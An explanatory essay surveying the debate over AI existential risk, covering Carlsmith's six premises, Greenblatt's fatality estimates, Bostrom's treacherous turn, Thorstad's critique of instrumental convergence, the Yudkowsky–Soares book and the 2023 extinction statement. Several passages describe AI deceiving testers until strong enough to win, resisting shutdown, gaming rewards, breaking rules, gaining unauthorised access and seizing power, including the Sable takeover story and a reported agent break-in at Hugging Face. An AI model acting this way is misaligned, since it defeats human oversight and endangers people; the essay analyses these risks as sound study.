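π*r*<sup>2</sup> / 4π*d*<sup>2</sup> = (*r* / 2*d*)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, but nearly all life on Earth depends on it. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would cut off this sunlight even if its goals had nothing to do with Earth.

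By 2010, Yudkowsky's own group had shifted its argument from people's atoms to energy. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) dismissed a revolt by resentful robots as science fiction. They thought the danger was that people need scarce resources to survive and an AI might have other uses for those resources. Soares writes that the AI doesn't need anyone's body because "consuming the sun works just fine".

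He also thinks an AI might burn the living world. He estimates from memory that a square metre of it holds about ten times the energy that the same area receives in a day of sunlight. If that is right, all the forests, animals and people on Earth hold about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, which would matter only to an AI that needed energy very quickly.

A machine could make the Earth uninhabitable without reaching the Sun. In a comment below Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate as a by-product. Factories, power stations and computers take up land and give off heat, and machines could keep adding more of them long after the planet had become too hot for people. The serious form of the claim therefore concerns land, energy and habitat rather than the atoms in people's bodies. People would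 die much as forest animals do when farmers clear the trees.

### Space and trade as protection

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has long argued that space suits robots far better than it suits people, and that it offers vastly more resources than the Earth's thin layer of life, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. On this view, advanced AIs would leave Earth and get their resources elsewhere.

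But the richest source of material beyond Earth is the Sun. Jessica Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Asteroids contain very little by comparison.

Yudkowsky made a more general reply in 2024, when the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault had a fortune of about $170 billion. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is to the Sun's total output as $77 is to that fortune, and Arnault doesn't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich. He would also have to want to. Yudkowsky added that an AI that did want people alive would not need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

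He is right that size cannot replace the wish to keep people alive. But the more an AI owns, the smaller the fraction it gives up by sparing them, so the wish doesn't have to be as strong.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people could pay for their sunlight. The principle assumes that both parties continue to exist and keep what they already have, and people may not be able to make more out of the Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. Soares argues that an AI capable of rearranging matter at will could turn people into something more useful to trade with.

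This reply assumes an AI with overwhelming power. AIs that still relied on people to make their chips and run their power stations would have good reason to bargain with them. Several AIs of similar strength might too, if they needed allies against one another. Trade could protect people while these conditions lasted, but it is hard to see what would make them permanent.

### Whether a little kindness would be enough

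Christiano thinks Soares's essay skips the key question of how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guesses that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. To keep the Earth habitable, the AI might have to delay its expansion into space by about a month. Because the universe is expanding and carrying distant galaxies out of reach, there is a limit to how far the AI could ever spread, and a month's delay would lose it only a sliver at the outer edge.

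An AI that cared about people even slightly would presumably give up so small a share of its resources for them. A trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year, and Christiano observes that most societies would spend far more on things that matter little to them, such as helping aliens, respecting gods they don't believe in or seeing fictional characters treated well.

Soares answered that he had claimed only that an utterly indifferent AI would kill everyone, which Christiano largely accepts. They disagree about whether an AI would be utterly indifferent. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is nearly as hard as the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like people. But he expects it would then build its own improved version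 of them, as people who set out to protect nature might end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

If Arnault, the billionaire in Yudkowsky's analogy, gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things to spend $77 on. Similarly, an AI that chose at random what to use its resources for would be very unlikely to choose keeping people alive. Christiano's argument suggests that the choice might not be random, because people would have created the AI and dealt with it from the beginning.

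Christiano has the better case on how confident anyone should be. Researchers don't understand how trained systems form preferences well enough to be nearly certain that an AI will care about people, or that it won't. But his position isn't very reassuring, because he put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, tried to put numbers on this dispute. Assuming that misaligned AIs had already seized effectively all power, he estimated that on average about half of the people alive at the time would die, and that there was a 25% chance of extinction. He described the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

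| Cause of death | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AIs | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not already caused extinction | about 25% of people on average | 5% |

The figures for industrial expansion follow Christiano's reasoning. Greenblatt thought it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else who cared, such as aliens they met later, would reward them for it. He gave a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, might be caught in an industrial race with one another, or might neglect the task, as human organisations usually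 neglect their smallest priorities. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a survival chance of nearly 70%. He then raised it somewhat, because the AIs might care much more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly.

The result depends almost entirely on the 85%. One reader commented that he would put it at no more than 10 to 15%, because an AI whose training had gone wrong enough for it to seize power would probably not have learned to care about people in any form they would recognise. If the 85% is replaced with 12%, and the chance that a slight motive fails stays at 20%, industrial expansion would kill most people in about nine cases out of ten.

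A slight motive does little to prevent the other two causes of death. Because training data is full of material about people, an AI could develop strong wishes about them that they would hate, such as rewiring their brains so that they approve of it. Greenblatt counts such changes as death if they turn someone into a very different person without consent, though he considers them unlikely.

Christiano worries more about violence during the takeover, when a weaker AI may be more dangerous. A very powerful system could control people with little effort, whereas one that might still lose has a reason to kill them. He considers war between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Delaying a few days to spare humans would hardly matter to the AIs as a group, but it could make one of them lose the war. Soares expects any such fight to be short, because he thinks a single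 system could quickly gain a decisive lead.

An AI that kept people alive might still not preserve the Earth. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and that scanning their brains and running them as software would take even fewer. In all of these cases, people would have permanently lost control of their future.

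For that reason, the people in this dispute think it matters surprisingly little in practice. Greenblatt thinks people should act the same way on AI whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%. Christiano finds the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable at 10%, 50% or 90%. But another participant in Christiano's exchange with Soares objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. To them, a one-in-four chance of being killed is very different from near certainty.

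## The argument that AI would seek power, 2014 to 2025

Greenblatt's figures apply to the case where misaligned AIs have already taken over. They don't address whether any AI would try to take over and succeed. Since 2014, several writers have broken that question into steps so that critics can identify the step they think is wrong.

### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience. In a chapter on whether doom is the default outcome, Bostrom reasoned that the first superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Its goals might have nothing to do with human welfare, according to the orthogonality thesis. It would still have reason to gather resources and remove threats at people's expense, because of instrumental convergence.

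Bostrom argued that a misaligned system could pass its developers' tests and still turn against them later, which he called the treacherous turn. If the system understood its own situation, it would behave well while it was weak, because developers retrain or shut down systems that misbehave. It would stop cooperating only once it was strong enough to win. A good record could even make people less careful. Smarter driverless cars crash less often, so developers could conclude that intelligence makes machines safer, and this might remain true until a misaligned system became strong enough to cause a disaster.

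Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that worked through the book, considered this the book's most important chapter and predicted that critics would attack its reasoning. One complaint is that no evidence could count against the theory, because a deceptive system would also behave well, but this holds only if the system deceives perfectly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is secretly misaligned. If a misaligned system would certainly pass a safety test, a pass leaves the figure at 10%. If it had a 50% chance of failing, a pass lowers the figure to about 5%, and passing four independent tests of this kind lowers it to below 1%.

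AI systems will probably be bad at deception before they are good at it, so developers should get some warning, and they have already had some. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites examples of deception by current systems. It adds that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes a passed test less reassuring.

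### Carlsmith's six premises

The most careful version of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He began from the premise that building agents much more intelligent than people is dangerous. He did not rely heavily on the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a cleverer species. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, he pointed out, but have never controlled the fate of mice. They also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will shape the AI systems they build.

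He worried that an AI system that sought power would try to defeat the people who wanted to correct it. Such an accident would differ from nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the people cleaning it up.

Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems with three properties. The systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith estimated the chance that each premise would come true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones had.

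In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The table gives their median answers, as reported in Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
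| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
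| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise was that collections of specialised tools might do the work without any single system that plans. On the third, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

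He gave the fourth premise 65% because, once the first three hold, tempting but unsafe systems exist, and the least careful developers will use them and put pressure on the rest. The fifth premise is a much bigger step, from a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, to the loss of human control. Smaller disasters might lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans before a larger one happened. People have held back from human cloning, and several countries cut their use of nuclear power after accidents.

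Multiplying the six figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that do not fit the premises exactly. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling the probabilities of the third and fifth premises, from 40% to 80% each, raises it to about 21%, while halving them to 20% lowers it to 1.3%.

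A reader in late 2026 might instead raise the probabilities of the first two premises, because AI agents that plan are in wide use and rival or beat the best people in fields such as mathematics and computer security. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives an overall probability of just under 10%.

Carlsmith's estimate ranged from 1% to 40% when he used low and high figures, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also distrusted detailed visions of the future, and noted that he mostly discussed the subject with people already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

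### The trouble with multiplying

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was much too low. Carlsmith had also written a three-step version of the argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares gave the same steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of his remaining hope was that humanity had more time than he expected.

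He suspected that even 77% was too low, because of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had cleared four, the same reasoning put his chance at 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

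Yudkowsky argues that people go wrong in such calculations because they don't imagine how different the world would have to be for the early steps to have come true. They also forget other routes to the same result, and they avoid assigning very high probabilities, so a long enough list of steps makes anything look unlikely.

The failure to imagine a different world is especially relevant to AI. If four independent steps each have a 50% chance, all four happen about 6% of the time. But suppose the steps all depend on how careless the AI industry is. Each has an 80% chance in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but all four now happen about 21% of the time.

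The superforecasters' answers may show this effect. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Part of the gap could arise because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

Multiplying the probabilities is sound as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account. Another of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors will ever revive frozen bodies. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did take the earlier steps into account, and he wanted to see more cases of the method going wrong before anyone called it a fallacy. Carlsmith knew of the problem and wrote his three-step version partly as a check. It also gave about 5%, but he had chosen its figures to be consistent with the original six, so the agreement is weak evidence. He warned that a shorter argument can hide steps that still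 have to happen.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The second question can reverse the bias that comes from multiplying the probabilities of many steps, because the steps then lead to safety instead of disaster. If lasting safety requires five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, humanity has only a 33% chance of getting there. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps to disaster should therefore do the same for the steps to safety, and find out why the answers differ.

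### Whether a machine would want power

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the argument fails at a much earlier step. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Animals want to survive, they wrote, because evolution removed those that didn't. A machine has no such history, so it can be extremely intelligent without wanting to survive, unless someone builds that drive in.

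This is a good answer to films about resentful robots, but it is less effective against instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell notes that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. LeCun replies that engineers can build in safeguards that outweigh such reasons. He and Russell would then disagree about how hard it is to make safeguards work, which is the subject of Carlsmith's third premise.

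In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a more precise objection. The argument needs agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad finds that its leading defenders have established only that power is useful to an agent, or that the agent will seek some power, as most people do when they ask for a salary. An agent may not go further even if more power would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

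He examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in any one of nine other states. Each of the ten states carries a different reward, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, shutdown carries the highest reward in one-tenth of the shuffles. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on. More generally, suppose one choice leads to all the futures that another does, apart from differences in their labels, and to others as well. Then, among the shuffles that favour one choice over the other, most favour the choice with more futures.

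Thorstad's counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has a hundred states and the outside world has nine, shuffling the rewards puts the best one in Dreamland 100 times out of 109. So if the theorem predicts behaviour, developers can easily make AI safe by adding a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that a hundred ways of counting sheep are not much better than being switched off, counting states reveals little about what agents will do.

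This is a convincing objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Training doesn't set an agent's goals by shuffling them, so a result that holds for most shuffles may not hold for the goals a real agent acts on.

Thorstad's evidence about present systems is weaker. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a system that gives the right answer in a conversation may still behave differently during a long task. Rendall and colleagues point to AI agents that have since knowingly broken rules to get a reward.

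As an early reviewer of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, and put the overall probability at about one in five million. His 2026 paper shows that well-known arguments for a claim fall short. That is a reason to be unsure of the claim, but it does not justify near certainty that the claim is false.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

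Yudkowsky and Soares made the strongest version of the argument in a book published in September 2025. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and knowledge, everyone on Earth will die, though they don't claim to know when. Kraus (2025) sets out their reasoning in detail in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the fact that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Training adjusts billions of numbers over months, and nobody can read the result the way a programmer reads ordinary code. They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

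They argue that training for success also produces something like wants. The chess program Stockfish defends its queen and sets traps because such moves help it win, and in that modest sense it "wants" to win, whether or not it feels anything. This is their answer to LeCun and others who see no reason for a machine to have drives. Companies are already trying to build agents that pursue goals with less supervision.

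Training does not determine which goals a system ends up with. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat that helped with both. In a modern supermarket, the same taste leads them to ice cream. Training might likewise produce a system that is helpful in every situation its developers try, but whose real goals lead it to do strange things once it has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system with such goals would have little use for people.

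The last step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that humanity may get only one try. Developers can study a weak system safely because it can't kill them when it fails, but they can't safely study the first system strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth and can't bring back for repairs. They also compare it to a nuclear reactor, where a small error can grow faster than the operators can react, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one case the defenders missed. They want an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence.

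Most reviewers who liked the book were less certain than its authors. A sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong agreed with the thesis but would add "probably" before "dies". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* credited the two writers' institute with moral clarity in a field where most people, including the reviewer, are uncertain and confused. Collier's *More Was Possible* was harsher. It found the book easier to read than the pair's earlier work but less coherent, and said they don't fully explain their premises.

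Kraus gives the most useful criticism because he goes through the argument step by step. On goals, he notes that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, examine the system and change the process. This weakens the comparison with ice cream, but supervision helps only if the engineers can recognise a bad goal. He also thinks near-future AI could help with alignment research while being safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment alone would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. The second objection is more serious, but Kraus rightly calls it a bold claim, since people can sometimes check work they couldn't have done themselves.

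Kraus argues that intelligence does not guarantee victory. In a story in the book, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Better security or closer monitoring might have stopped it at several points. Other AI systems might also get in its way, unless they all joined forces against people.

Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as soon as its training ends. Yet its developers do no serious safety testing, and nobody suspects that AI is behind its attacks. Kraus thought it implausible that society would still be so passive when AI was that capable. By late 2026 he looked largely right. Developers were testing their models, some governments had passed AI safety laws, and investigators had correctly blamed AI agents for that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. But the break-in happened during a test, and the testing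 hadn't prevented it.

### One jump or many steps

The idea that there is only one try depends on a sharp break between systems too weak to be dangerous and systems too strong to stop. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from each generation how to control the next. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a break.

Soares had gone into more detail in his comments on Carlsmith's report. He argued that if someone gets only 90% of the way to designing a microscopic machine, the machine won't work. He would also expect to achieve things with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't achieve with a million hours from six-year-olds. Carlsmith found this comparison more persuasive than the first example, to which he answered that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and that it took years of improvement before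 one could cross the Atlantic.

Yudkowsky (2016) had already challenged the economist Bryan Caplan in March 2016 to say which of several statements about unfriendly AI he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are "not automatically nice", that an AI with no hatred of people could harm them in pursuit of something else, and that it would hide its intentions until it was nearly certain to win.

But Caplan thought AI was unlikely to gain capability very rapidly or get far ahead of people. He believed the economist Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky on this point. Hanson had argued that progress would be spread across many projects, so no single system would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Caplan also thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice. He expected some governments to build nasty AIs on purpose, but he found this no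 scarier than the nasty governments themselves.

Caplan had accepted so much that his objection rested only on the speed and size of the gains. He later took the simpler view, quoted by Econlib, that AI is no more frightening than the people behind it because, like a domesticated animal, it is designed to serve its creators. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier answer, because if an AI can harm people by pursuing a badly chosen goal, it can be dangerous even when its creators mean no harm.

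Events since then have counted against both Caplan and Yudkowsky. Caplan wrote that he would be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years, and driverless taxis arrived sooner than that. In a comment below Caplan's reply, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could match people at everything an hour's conversation can test. He wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after such an AI appeared, or even if one appeared at all before the world ended. The best systems are now close to that standard and may already meet it. They improved over several years, with rival companies staying close behind one another, which looks more like what Hanson described. This pattern may not last, because AI now does a growing share of the research that improves AI.

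The two men also made a bet. In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world had ended.

### Which premises have evidence behind them

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) split Carlsmith's argument into separate claims to see what supported each. She concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues still quoted that conclusion with approval in October 2026, although some of the evidence has changed greatly.

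Carlsmith's first two premises were forecasts in 2021 and now mostly describe what can be observed. Companies sell AI agents that plan, and they compete to make them more capable.

The third premise has some evidence behind it, mainly from small failures. Thorstad describes a simulated agent meant to keep tomatoes watered. It was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He points out that these were simple systems and that their failures come nowhere near a wish to disempower humanity. Rule-breaking by today's much more capable agents is better evidence that training can leave bad goals in place. But none of this evidence shows that safe systems are *much* harder to build than unsafe ones that people would want to use, which is what the premise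 requires.

On the fourth premise, researchers have seen AI agents gain access that nobody gave them, but the damage has been a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars.

Nobody has observed anything like the fifth. The case for it relies on comparisons and on reasoning about what a far more intelligent opponent could do. Rendall and colleagues liken people trying to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. Kraus quotes a similar comparison from Yudkowsky and Soares, of cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. These comparisons assume an enormous gap in ability, so they are little help in judging a system that is only somewhat ahead of people and has to deal with other AIs, security teams and governments that have already been alarmed by a few incidents. The superforecasters also differ most from Carlsmith on this premise, giving it 5% against his 40%.

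The sixth premise is largely a moral judgement. Carlsmith gave this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%, since being good at predicting events doesn't make someone good at deciding what would be a catastrophe. Someone who expects machines to build a good future without people in charge will assign the premise a low probability, and no experiment could prove them wrong.

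## The extinction warning of 2023 and its critics

In May 2023 the worry behind Carlsmith's long, six-premise report reached a far larger public through a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. The group declared, without giving premises, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable dangers.

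The hundreds of signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed. Meta's executives did not, according to the online announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023). Neither did LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

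The statement was deliberately short. According to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. Extra claims would also have put off some signatories. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another American group, had called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. Someone who thought a pause foolish could still sign the new statement, because it didn't call for any specific action.

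It also gives no probability, no date and no explanation of how extinction would happen. A reader can't tell whether the signatories feared AI escaping control or people using it as a weapon, or whether they wanted more research, new laws or an end to AI development. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is loose, since either could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending the species. The word "extinction" also leaves out every existential risk that people would survive, such as permanent disempowerment.

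The statement therefore gave critics no argument to rebut. It did provide evidence that many people who understood the technology took the danger seriously enough to say so in public. The strength of that evidence depends on why they signed, and many critics began with that question.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Politicians took up the warning quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament in September 2023, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in a review of academic writing on the subject. That November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

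Some critics thought the subject was getting far too much attention. The editors of *Nature* wrote in June that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and wanted action on actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) examines their editorial. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued the same year that AI was already causing real harm and that talk of the end of humanity was hype. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru pointed out that some of the people raising the alarm had put billions of dollars into AI companies. These critics worried about problems such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography, misinformation and the policing of vulnerable groups.

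The critics' complaint has several parts, which need different evidence. Warnings of extinction might distract the public from present harms. They might use up money and lawmakers' time. Or they might make AI companies look more powerful than they are, which would help them sell their products.

Only the part about public concern has had a proper test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

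Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its present harms, and the third only good news about AI. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in how sensational they were. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

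The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms would have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
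| Their likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

With so many comparisons, some changes will look large by chance. After a correction for this, only the rise of 0.18 clearly differs from zero, and distraction would have produced a fall. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. It also did not reappear in the third experiment, although that experiment was not an exact repeat because it had no British participants. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

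This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that a new fear must replace an old one. It doesn't settle what years of coverage might do, since the study tested only five headlines in one sitting. Rating scales also let people say they are very worried about everything, whereas a parliament has to decide which bill to debate first. Hoes was cautious too, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

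Extinction seems to be a poor subject for holding the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They think people avoid the thought of death, underestimate exponential growth and see nothing of their own lives in stories about extinction.

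Nobody has run a comparable test on governments. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for putting present harms first because resources are limited. Its case also rests partly on the claim that progress in language models had slowed, which has since turned out to be wrong. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who say proposals such as SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, steered American policy towards speculative threats. The bill does show that lawmakers spent time on catastrophic risk, but it is an odd example of a favour to the industry, because it would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement a year earlier, opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

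That history suggests a narrower charge against the companies. Signing a sentence that demands nothing lets an executive appear responsible while resisting rules that would cost money. This may well be true of some signatories, but it is harder to believe that the whole warning was an advertisement. Meta also had AI to promote and stayed away, so commercial interest doesn't always favor signing. Hinton had left Google that month, and most of the academics who signed had no company to promote.

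The statement gave no argument, so it depended on the standing of the people who signed it. That made it fair to ask what they stood to gain, though motives are normally a poor guide to whether a claim is true. The executives' signatures therefore deserve less weight, and the independent scientists' more. Suspicion about motives has lasted. When a researcher at Anthropic spoke publicly about extinction in September 2026, weeks before the company sold shares to the public, many people saw it as either a blunder or fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

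### Andreessen's objection

A week after the statement, the investor Marc Andreessen published a nearly 7,000-word essay urging people to stop "freaking out" about AI, according to *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (Guzman, 2023). Andreessen had co-founded the web browser company Netscape and now ran a technology venture capital firm. He too suspected the motives of people who warned about AI, but he also thought that the claim itself made no sense and that nobody could test it.

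AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him as calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". His reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. AI is mathematics and software, which people own and control like any other technology.
2. It isn't alive, and billions of years of evolution have not prepared it to fight for survival.
3. Only something with that kind of history could decide to kill people.
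4. The claim that AI will decide to kill everyone therefore credits a machine with something that only a living creature can have.

He left the third step unstated. If that step is right, the claim contradicts itself and can be rejected without looking at any evidence.

The second step is true, but the third doesn't follow from it. LeCun and Zador made a similar argument in 2019, and instrumental convergence is as much an answer to Andreessen as it was to them. Another problem, less obvious when people discussed AI in the abstract, is that a system that didn't evolve can still learn to imitate the behaviour of beings that did. Developers train today's systems on enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about rivalry, fear and self-defence.

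In the first step, "own" and "control" mean different things. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but nobody at OpenAI told them to do it. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) presents human control as part of what AI is, but it is a prediction about how AI will behave. That prediction has been right about most software, and the dispute is about whether it will stay right.

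His conclusion is also narrower than it looks, since it concerns only machines that *decide* to kill. It doesn't apply to a terrorist using a very capable AI assistant, or to a machine that causes deaths as a side effect.

Andreessen's complaint about testing is stronger. On the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, he asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complained that the only reply he got was "You can't prove it won't happen!" He was right to find that reply weak, because people could say the same about any disaster they imagined.

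Bareis and colleagues, who have very different politics from Andreessen, agree with him about this. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. They think people can judge how plausible such futures are but can't prove or disprove them. They collected the papers in September 2024, so their review misses most of what researchers have since learned from AI agents.

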